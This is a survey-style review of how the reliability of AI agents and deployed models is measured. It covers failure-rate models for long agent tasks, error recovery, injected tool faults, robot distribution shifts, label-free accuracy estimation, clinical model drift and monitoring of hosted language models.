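Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure their length by how long a person takes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord fitted the resulting curve to results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

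People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that pooling results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

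Models also departed from a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on these data, found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task continues.

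Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve of success against task length can make an agent seem to improve during a task when it doesn't. Suppose an agent finds half of all tasks easy, with a 90% chance of completing each hour of work, and half hard, with a 10% chance. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%). A constant 50% chance per hour would give only 25% at two hours, so the agent seems to improve during the second hour. But its chance of completing each hour is constant within every task. Most runs on hard tasks fail in the first hour, so the runs that reach the second hour are mostly on easy tasks.

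Repeating each task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent in the example attempts every one-hour task twice, both attempts succeed on 41% of tasks, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. This is because, with a constant failure rate, completing one hour of work twice is as likely as completing two hours of work once. Zhao therefore looks for how many times longer tasks must be for the success rate on one attempt to fall to the rate at which two attempts at the original tasks both succeed. This factor is $2^{1/k}$, where $k$ describes how the failure rate changes within a task. It is 2 if the failure rate is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises.

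In METR's data, the median factor for the leading models was about 1.3 in one release and 1.4 in a later one, which suggests a rising failure rate. No model showed a clearly falling rate. The rise is less certain, because it disappeared in the later release when Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The method also assumes that hard tasks are equally common at every length. Even if the failure rate does rise, compounding errors might not be the cause, because an agent's difficulties might grow faster than human working time. Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

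Other tests from 2026 gave differing results about the baseline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that the constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell more abruptly, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes from 23,392 runs that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Average success over all ten models, however, fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5% instead of 34%. The 34% prediction is somewhat too low, because averaging before raising to the fourth power understates the contribution of the best models. On the longest tasks, average success rose slightly,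 to 52.1%. A constant failure rate doesn't allow such a rise, so these tasks were probably easier per step.

### How often agents repair their errors

Researchers can't tell from success rates alone how much agents recover from errors, so some examine the individual steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model to mark errors and repairs in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model. On two sets of tool-use tasks, 79% and 96% of runs contained at least one error. Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of the faulty steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs with errors.

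Agents recover from errors much better when a clear signal follows the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), agents in a simulated survival world mostly recovered after an explicit error, such as a message that a building site was invalid, though often after long trial and error. They did worse at remembering details and preparing for later stages when no message prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failure on long tasks less to the number of errors than to a first error that the agent doesn't notice.

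A model's repair rate also depends on which errors it makes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's few errors were probably the difficult ones. It would look worse on repair rate alone, although it made fewer than a fifth as many errors.

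*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sorted successful runs by hand into those where the agent avoided a pitfall and those where it made the error and then repaired it. With longer training examples, the first group rose from 42 to 54 and the second from 27 to 42, so both resistance and recovery seem to have improved.

### The cost of recovery

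Two agents can repair the same share of errors with very different amounts of work. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured this for ten methods of controlling simulated household robots, on 400 tasks such as finding and moving objects. It compared each robot's steps after a disturbance with those of undisturbed robots at the same stage of the same kind of task. For example, a robot disturbed halfway through tidying was compared with undisturbed robots that were also halfway through tidying.

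The recovery cost covers the period from step $t_d$, when the run departs from the clean pattern, to step $t_r$, when it returns to acceptable performance:

$$C = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\, g_t.$$

Here $\Delta\tau_t$ is the time a step took, and $\tau^*_t$ is the time it takes in clean runs. The factor $g_t$ grows as planning, movement and risk exceed their clean levels, and $W$ is the work that would remain at $t_d$ in a clean run.

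Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, had nearly the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8% of tasks), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's (57.3 versus 11.9). A lower recovery cost doesn't always mean fewer steps overall, since CoPAL used about 10% more simulated steps than Reflexion. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but succeeded on only 38.5% of tasks, so recovery cost should be reported together with success rate.

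Dividing by $W$ also makes the result depend on when a repair happens. Suppose a robot takes five steps of normal duration to recover, with $g_t = 4$ throughout. The result is 2 if ten units of work remained and 10 if only two did, although the repair was the same. Part of the difference between Reflexion and CoPAL could therefore come from when errors occurred in their runs.

In the study, a language model scores progress, efficiency and whether each action makes sense. These scores are used mainly in a separate measure of how erratically a robot behaves, while the recovery cost comes from system logs. A judge model biased toward one style of planning could therefore distort the stability ranking without much effect on the factor of 4.8. That factor depends more on the thresholds for leaving and re-entering acceptable performance, because a stricter re-entry threshold makes every recovery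 longer. The details of the judge model and its sensitivity checks are in an online repository, not in the paper. A convincing check would have people mark the start and end of recovery in a sample of runs, then show that the methods rank in the same order under several thresholds.

Thresholds matter even more for the study's "stress capacity", the highest level of stress at which performance remains acceptable. To decide what is acceptable, the study compares progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety with their required levels and averages the lowest few ratios. If the two lowest ratios are 0.6 and 1.5, they average 1.05 and the robot passes, even though it falls 40% short of one requirement. The robot would fail the paper's stricter test, which uses only the lowest ratio.

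Changes that lower recovery cost can worsen other results. Adding feedback about likely faults to one planner reduced its recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but its completion score under stress fell from 0.887 to 0.819.

### Failures injected into tools

Agents also have to recover from faults they didn't cause. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the tools of language-model agents fail. These failures occurred during the task, whereas the severity ladders for mathematics problems altered a question before the model saw it. Each tool call had a 40% chance of failing, with at most five failures per task. Some failures produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or server error, while others returned partial, outdated or false data without warning.

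If failures come and go at random, an agent that just repeats its calls may look skilful because the fault cleared. Chen and colleagues therefore decided in advance what recovery would require in each task. In some tasks retrying could work, in others the agent had to switch to a different tool, and in the rest no solution remained, so the agent should stop and ask for help.

Seven models attempted ten sets of tasks, with and without failures. Success was lower with failures in 69 of the 70 pairs of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. The remaining pair had only 50 tasks, and its 6-point improvement was within the noise, as were several of the smaller losses. The comparison holds the tasks fixed, so the failures caused the large drops. It doesn't show how much of each drop was avoidable, because nobody measured how well an ideal recovery strategy would do when some of the data are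 wrong without any warning.

Two interventions reduced the loss. The first, Bayesian Tool Memory, adds notes to the agent's context listing alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and the estimated chance of recovering from each kind of failure. The second trains the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with injected failures. The table gives success on 402 retail tasks that Chen and colleagues kept out of training.

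| Qwen3-4B | No failures | Injected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

When no failures occurred, the success rate hardly changed, so the gains came from handling failures better. Together the interventions closed 20.7 points of a 44.2-point gap, a little under half. The notes helped most with obvious failures, adding 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses. When tools returned false data, the notes lowered success by 4.6 points, while training raised it by 10.5.

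After every task, the system updated the estimates in its notes using the benchmark's success-or-failure result, which a deployed agent might not have. Most of the benefit didn't depend on these results: on a larger set that included the training tasks, the original model scored 23.2%, notes with fixed estimates 37.8%, and notes with updated estimates 41.6%. The failure rate was deliberately severe. When only 5% of calls could fail, the combined gain was 9.0 points. The scores exclude tasks with no solution because the benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly, so they don't measure whether the agents know when to give up.

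### Changes before and during a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark with 22 shifts that are present from the start of a task and 20 that arrive while a robot is working. Its simulated robot arms follow spoken-style instructions, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The paper tested 17 control models on eight tasks held out for evaluation.

Success fell by an average of 32.1 points under shifts present from the start and 26.5 points under shifts introduced during the task. The two averages cover different changes, so they don't show that later shifts are easier to handle. Comparing the same type of change at both times is more informative. A model called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where an object belonged had moved before the start, but only 29.2% when that place moved during the task. With a changed camera view, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the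 change was present from the start and 60.8% when it came during the task.

A change during the task leaves the earlier steps undisturbed, which probably helped with the camera. But it can also make an action wrong after it has begun, as when the robot is reaching for a place that has just moved. A test that applies every shift at the start measures resistance to new conditions but gives little evidence of whether the robot can revise a plan.

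The researchers studied recovery by comparing no intervention with three interventions: pausing, replaying actions from an undisturbed run, and returning the robot to its earlier position. The table gives average success across the shifts introduced during a task.

| Model | Undisturbed | Carry on | Pause | Replay | Reset position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
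| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% | 74.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 74.7% |

Replaying the old actions made performance worse on average, as expected when the scene has changed. Pausing brought four of the five models almost back to their undisturbed scores. This recovery is suspiciously large, since a pause can't return a moved object to its place. Some of the gain may have come from temporary stresses that ended during the pause.

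Combined shifts produced the largest losses. With one pair of starting shifts, five models succeeded 70% to 88% of the time under the first shift alone and 87% to 99% under the second alone, but only 9% to 13% under both. For OpenVLA-OFT, multiplying the separate effects predicts about 68% success, but the observed rate was 12.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents such results as evidence that robustness to single shifts doesn't carry over to combinations.

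Another possibility is that the combination made most of the eight evaluation tasks impossible for any controller. All five models, though very different, scored close to 12.5%, which is what a model would score by succeeding every time on one task and never on the other seven. A person could check this by attempting the same eight tasks with the simulated arm, which would also supply the missing baseline.

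## Evidence from deployed systems

The agents above worked in simulators or on benchmark tasks, and the replays used stored records. In live use, users, sensors and databases supply the stress, so nobody has to design it, and it includes kinds that no tester would have thought of. But the observed score and the baseline it is compared with both become hard to measure. The score requires labels, which often come late or never. The baseline requires a control, such as a frozen copy or a retrained reference, which owners seldom run. Several conditions may also change in the same month, so even a clearly measured fall can have no obvious cause.

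*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) lists how long labels take to arrive for four clinical systems. Labels take one to three days for a model that predicts transfer to intensive care, and 3 to 14 days for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Confirmed diagnoses at a specialist clinic take two to eight weeks, so a failure of that clinic's model could take two months to measure.

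### Estimating accuracy from agreement

One way around missing labels is to count how often different models agree. Two classifiers agree on an input if they predict the same class, whether or not the class is right, so agreement needs no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when the accuracies of many neural networks follow a common trend under a shift, the agreement between pairs of those networks follows nearly the same trend. The simpler of their two estimators, ALine-S, uses this as follows:

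1. Run a collection of networks on labelled ordinary data and on unlabelled shifted data.
2. For every pair of networks, compute the share of inputs on which they agree, separately for each dataset.
3. Convert these shares to probits and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$, which predicts agreement on the shifted data from agreement on the ordinary data.
4. Put each model's labelled accuracy on ordinary data through the same line:

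$$\Phi^{-1}(\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b.$$

For CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected to replicate CIFAR-10, the agreement line has $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore score 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%, so using labels would have changed the prediction by less than a percentage point.

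The second estimator, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others. Let $x_j$ be the probit of model $j$'s ordinary accuracy and $w_j$ the unknown probit of its shifted accuracy. Let $r_{jk}$ be the distance of the pair's agreement above or below the agreement line. Rearranged, the method's equation for each pair is

$$\frac{w_j + w_k}{2} = a\,\frac{x_j + x_k}{2} + b + r_{jk}.$$

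With at least three models there are enough equations to solve for every $w_j$ by least squares.

The table shows how tightly the two lines fit and the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The last column is for a common alternative, which sets a confidence threshold on labelled data and estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs above it.

| Shifted data | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | ALine-S error | ALine-D error | Confidence threshold error |
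|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

On the wildlife and tissue images, agreement is scattered, so the owner can see without any labels that the estimate is unreliable. But a close fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement fits a line almost perfectly, but its slope is 0.84 while the slope for accuracy is 0.77, and the estimates are off by nearly 4 points.

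Nobody had explained why the two lines should match, and they don't for older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. An owner with only one network can use versions saved during its training in place of a collection of networks. When Baek and colleagues tried this, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### A gap that is zero by construction

These estimates can forecast a score, but they can't show whether a model beat the trend. Effective robustness requires an observed shifted accuracy to compare with the trend's prediction. ALine-S reads that accuracy off the trend itself, so the subtraction becomes

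$$\Phi(a x_j + b) - \Phi(a x_j + b) = 0$$

for every model, including one that has failed completely and one that is unusually robust. Using a baseline line fitted earlier to labelled accuracies doesn't help. The result is then the distance between two lines, which in the CIFAR-10.1 example is +0.7 points for every model that scores 95% on ordinary data.

ALine-D can give a gap other than zero, but not a trustworthy one. If $e_j$ is model $j$'s estimated distance from the line, the equation for a pair reduces to

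$$\frac{e_j + e_k}{2} = r_{jk}.$$

The gaps are calculated entirely from agreement between models, and they average zero over the collection because the residuals of the fitted line do. They can have the wrong sign. Suppose models 1 and 2 make the same mistakes under a shift, while model 3 gets many of those inputs right. Models 1 and 2 then agree with each other more than the line predicts, say $r_{12} = 0.2$, and with model 3 less than it predicts, with $r_{13} = r_{23} = -0.1$. Solving the three equations gives $e_1 = e_2 = 0.2$ and $e_3 = -0.4$, so the most robust model gets the worst gap.

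On ImageNetV2, the average error of about 2 points is larger than the effective robustness of most models (their gap from the trend). Measuring that gap therefore requires at least a labelled sample of the new data.

### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* compared ten label-free estimators on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset it measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the true accuracies, which is 1 if the estimator ranks the models correctly and −1 if it reverses their order.

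The agreement method had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other estimator. Its correlation was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions and 0.996 on ImageNetV2, but 0.508 on the wildlife cameras, −0.530 on chest X-rays from a poorly served group of patients and −0.637 on the tissue images. Nine of the ten estimators passed 0.7 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only one did on the X-rays. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, so they made the estimators look more dependable than they are.

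The negative result on tissue is consistent with Baek and colleagues' average error of 5.5 points there, because an estimator can get the general level of accuracy roughly right and still rank the models badly. An estimator that is 10 points too high for every model, on the other hand, has a perfect rank correlation. The benchmark therefore suits someone choosing among models for one new dataset. Someone with a single deployed model and a new dataset every month needs to know how much accuracy the model has lost.

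### Reproducing a shift on old, labelled data

Many owners track only how far the inputs have moved. The software library from Fernández-Narro and colleagues, for example, reports the Jensen–Shannon distance between batches of data, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the share of records with no age rises from zero to 60%, the distance for that field is 0.63, even though a model that ignores age would perform no worse.

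In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a shift's effect on model performance directly, by recreating the shift on old records whose labels are known. This is difficult because different causes can produce the same change in the data. For example, suppose a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will leave, or because a database fault replaces some listening totals with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

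Earlier methods of estimating a deployed model's performance assume that the data changed for only one reason. Importance weighting gives more weight to old records that resemble recent ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches old records to new ones and carries the labels over, which suits a data fault. Leest and colleagues simulated both changes together and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of departures it detects. The estimate was off by 0.11 with importance weighting and by 0.36 with optimal transport. Both errors were larger than the 0.06 that resulted from assuming nothing had changed.

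Their own method has four steps:

1. Use the data pipeline's records to find which faults have appeared and how often, such as a missing age in 60% of cases.
2. Inflict the same faults on the old, labelled records.
3. Reweight those records so that the features the faults didn't touch have their recent distribution.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against their known labels.

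An invented example shows why both changes matter. Half of the original subscribers are young and half are older, and the model is 90% accurate for the young and 80% accurate for the older ones. A fault lowers these accuracies to 70% and 78%, and young people now make up 80% of subscribers.

| Changes reproduced | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| Population only | 88.0% |
| Fault only | 74.0% |
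| Both | 71.6% |

By the same calculation, fixing the fault would raise accuracy in the current population from 71.6% to 88%, a gain of 16.4 points. A test on the old population would have shown a gain of 11 points.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets, subscriptions to a streaming service, trip durations and loans. The records and the population changes were real, but the faults were simulated. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the four sources.

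| Fault and data | No change assumed | Population only | Fault only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, twelve datasets | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Missing values, subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Missing values, loans | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Altered conversions, twelve datasets | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Altered conversions, subscriptions | 13.5 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Altered conversions, loans | 8.6 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

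The combined method, which reproduces both changes, had the lowest error in every row, though its advantage over older methods was sometimes small. For loans with missing values, for example, optimal transport was off by 1.6 points. F1 scores were harder to estimate than accuracy. With missing values, the combined method's F1 estimate for subscriptions was off by 6.8 points, and its estimate for loans was slightly worse than assuming no change.

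These conditions were favourable, because the experimenters specified which faults they had introduced. When four faults occurred at once and only some were specified, the method's error grew with each one left out. The method also assumes that people with the same values on the unaffected features still behave as they did before. In a twelve-week illustration with the streaming data, the estimate missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but a change in behaviour that the features don't record would produce this kind of error.

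The same illustration shows that an obvious fault is not always the one worth repairing. In week 6, a large share of user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed list of payment methods would have helped the most. In week 12, refreshing stale listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

### Clinical models after release

Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, during which their weights, inputs and decision thresholds stayed the same. System A predicts patient deterioration on the wards, B predicts sepsis, C supports diagnosis at specialist clinics, and D predicts bad outcomes from scans.

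The study measures two properties of a risk model. Discrimination, measured by the AUC, is how well it ranks people by risk. Calibration is how well its predicted probabilities match the actual rates, and one can check it by fitting

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{actual risk}) = c + m \cdot \operatorname{logit}(\text{predicted risk}).$$

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope $m$ of 1 and an intercept $c$ of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

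| System | AUC before release | AUC, months 0–5 | AUC, later | Slope before release | Slope, months 0–5 | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration failed earlier and more consistently than discrimination. The evidence is good for A and B, whose calibration slopes fell well outside the original 95% intervals within six months while the AUC barely moved. D supports the conclusion less well, because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the same period and the intervals for its calibration slope still overlapped.

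System A's later intercept was −0.36. Kopanitsa doesn't specify in the methods whether it came from the same regression as the slope or was estimated with the slope fixed at 1, which is also common practice. If it came from the same regression, a predicted risk of 80% now corresponds to an actual risk of 65%, and a predicted 5% to an actual 8%. An ordinary patient with a predicted risk of 9% would have an actual risk of about 12% in that case, but 6.5% if the slope was fixed at 1.

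Changes in the flow of data tracked the decline more closely than changes in patient demographics. For System A, the standardised coefficient linking the slope to missing inputs was −0.42, compared with −0.05 for demographics. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Kopanitsa is right to present these as associations, because each system has at most 24 monthly observations and quantities that drift over two years will often correlate.

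Missing inputs are still a useful warning because an owner can count them the same day instead of waiting weeks for diagnoses. But the study didn't compare the model with a retrained one, so it doesn't show how much of each drop in accuracy came from a harder task or how much an update would have recovered.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

A clinical model can also change the outcomes that later serve as its labels. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model whose warnings lead to successful treatment as a victim of its own success. For example, if a model correctly warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and prompt treatment prevents it, the record contains a warning and no collapse, which looks like a false alarm.

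In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model warns about 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and extra treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80.

| | If nobody acted | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Warned patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unwarned patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 40% | 20% |
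| Share of deteriorations with a warning | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as it was at release, but both measures have fallen. If treatment had saved all 80, both would be zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. Let $D$ be deterioration, $W$ a warning, and $E$ the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model caused. The share of warnings that would have been correct had nobody acted on the model is

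$$P(D \mid W) - \frac{E}{P(W)}.$$

In the example, the model lowered the rate from 10% to 6%, so $E = -0.04$. The formula gives $0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40$, which is the true value.

Finding $E$ is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the number of patients treated before and after the model's release and the effect of treatment on each group. The effect of treatment has to come from a causal analysis, which assumes that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm this assumption. The method also covers only models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through warnings.

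In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. Without the correction, when the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the measured share of deteriorations that had a warning was about 40% too low, and the measured share of warnings that were correct was about 65% too low. Nobody has yet tried the correction on a live system.

The most direct solution is to hide the warnings for a random group of patients, who then serve as a control. But once doctors rely on a model, hiding its warnings may put those patients at risk. This is less of a problem for a hospital that has not yet switched a model on, which could collect the comparison during a gradual release.

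Prevented outcomes probably don't explain most of Kopanitsa's results. System C predicts a diagnosis, which a warning can't easily prevent, yet its calibration drifted too. Successful prevention should also have lowered outcome rates unless patients were becoming sicker, but the rates stayed nearly constant, at 8.7% to 9.1% for System A. For System A, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because its outcome is transfer to intensive care and a warning may lead staff to transfer the patient, which makes the warning look correct.

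### Where field results and replays differ

In both field studies and replays, recalibrating a model was easier than restoring its ability to rank cases. In the loan replay, yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error but left the AUC unchanged. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three surgical risk models over data from 2014 to 2023, using a procedure that updated them when their calibration worsened. The updates stabilized the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. But after six updates, the readmission model's accuracy and calibration were both at least comparable to their initial levels.

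Calibration failed in different ways across these studies. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* tested a model on later years of a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020. Discrimination held and the calibration slope stayed near 1, but the model predicted too many deaths, which changing the intercept would have fixed. Discrimination and slope held even though 15 of 37 adjusted risk factors had significantly different effects between the earlier and later years, apparently because the changes partly cancelled out. Kopanitsa's live systems had slopes as low as 0.69, which changing the intercept cannot fix.

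A plausible reason is that a registry holds completed records, while a live system must predict from whatever has arrived. A replay on completed records doesn't reproduce the gaps left by late laboratory results and half-written notes, and those gaps tracked the decline in Systems A and B. Laboratory tests of a model can simulate missing values, but testers usually remove values at random, whereas the hospital's missing values were concentrated in the most recent measurements.

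Performance also fell less in the field than in some replays. Kopanitsa's systems lost 0.02 to 0.07 in AUC, whereas the hospital-death model in *Wild-Time* lost 0.18, but *Wild-Time* had selected for large drops.

How staff use a system also affects its performance, and testing the model alone doesn't capture this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a sepsis model at one regional health system. Many hospitals temporarily mute repeated alerts to avoid overloading staff. When the analysis included muting, the AUC for the same model and patients fell to 0.53, barely above chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off early false alarms, which muted the alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

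### Hosted models that change without notice

In the clinical studies, the model stayed fixed while its surroundings changed. With a hosted language model, which customers reach over the internet, the provider can change the model too, by replacing the weights, editing hidden instructions, lowering the numerical precision or installing new serving software. If a customer's results get worse, the cause may be any of these changes, harder requests or chance.

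Repeating a fixed test removes the harder requests. The customer keeps the questions, prompt, settings and scoring rule the same and runs the test on a schedule. Each question should run several times on each date, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If question $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of a correct answer, the standard error of the average score over $n$ questions and $k$ runs is

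$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}.$$

With 200 questions, five runs and $p_i = 0.8$ for every question, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.3 points. The difference between two dates then has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so a fall from 80% to 78% could easily be sampling noise.

Even a larger fall doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. Suppose a company uses a hosted model to mark customer messages as urgent or not, and tests it only on urgent messages. The model's behaviour changes as follows.

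| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages marked urgent | 95% | 60% |
| Other messages marked urgent | 90% | 20% |
| Score on the company's test | 95% | 60% |
| Score on a balanced test | 52.5% | 70% |

The company's score falls by 35 points, although the model has become better at telling urgent messages from non-urgent ones. Before the change, it marked almost everything urgent, which scores well on a test that contains only urgent messages. If the scoring rule is strict, a change in the format of the answers can also lower the score without the model having become worse.

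To tell changed behaviour from lost ability, the customer can rescore the saved answers with a more tolerant rule, balance the test and try several differently worded prompts. If the score recovers under any of these, the model can still do the task, and a new prompt may be enough. If the score stays low under all of them, that is good evidence of lost ability. The original score still matters in both cases, because the customer's software may have stopped working.

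Averages can hide a fault that affects only some requests. If 5% of requests reach a faulty server where accuracy is 30% instead of 80%, average accuracy falls by 2.5 points, which is within the noise of the test above. But a customer whose requests all go to that server sees accuracy fall by 50 points. Recording the time and region of every request and spreading the runs over the day helps distinguish a faulty server, which produces clusters of errors, from sampling noise, which scatters errors evenly over time.

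As a control, the customer can also run the test on an open-weight model on their own unchanged computer, which would reveal an accidental change in the scoring program. If the provider still offers an earlier dated version of the hosted model, running both versions at the same time isolates the effect of the newer one, though a change in the serving software could affect both. The questions should stay private so that later models can't train on them.

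A fixed test also becomes less representative as customers' requests change. Evaluators can add a labelled sample of recent requests and run both test sets on the dated and current versions of the model. The results form a small matrix, like the one used in replays, that separates the effect of the new requests from that of the provider's update.
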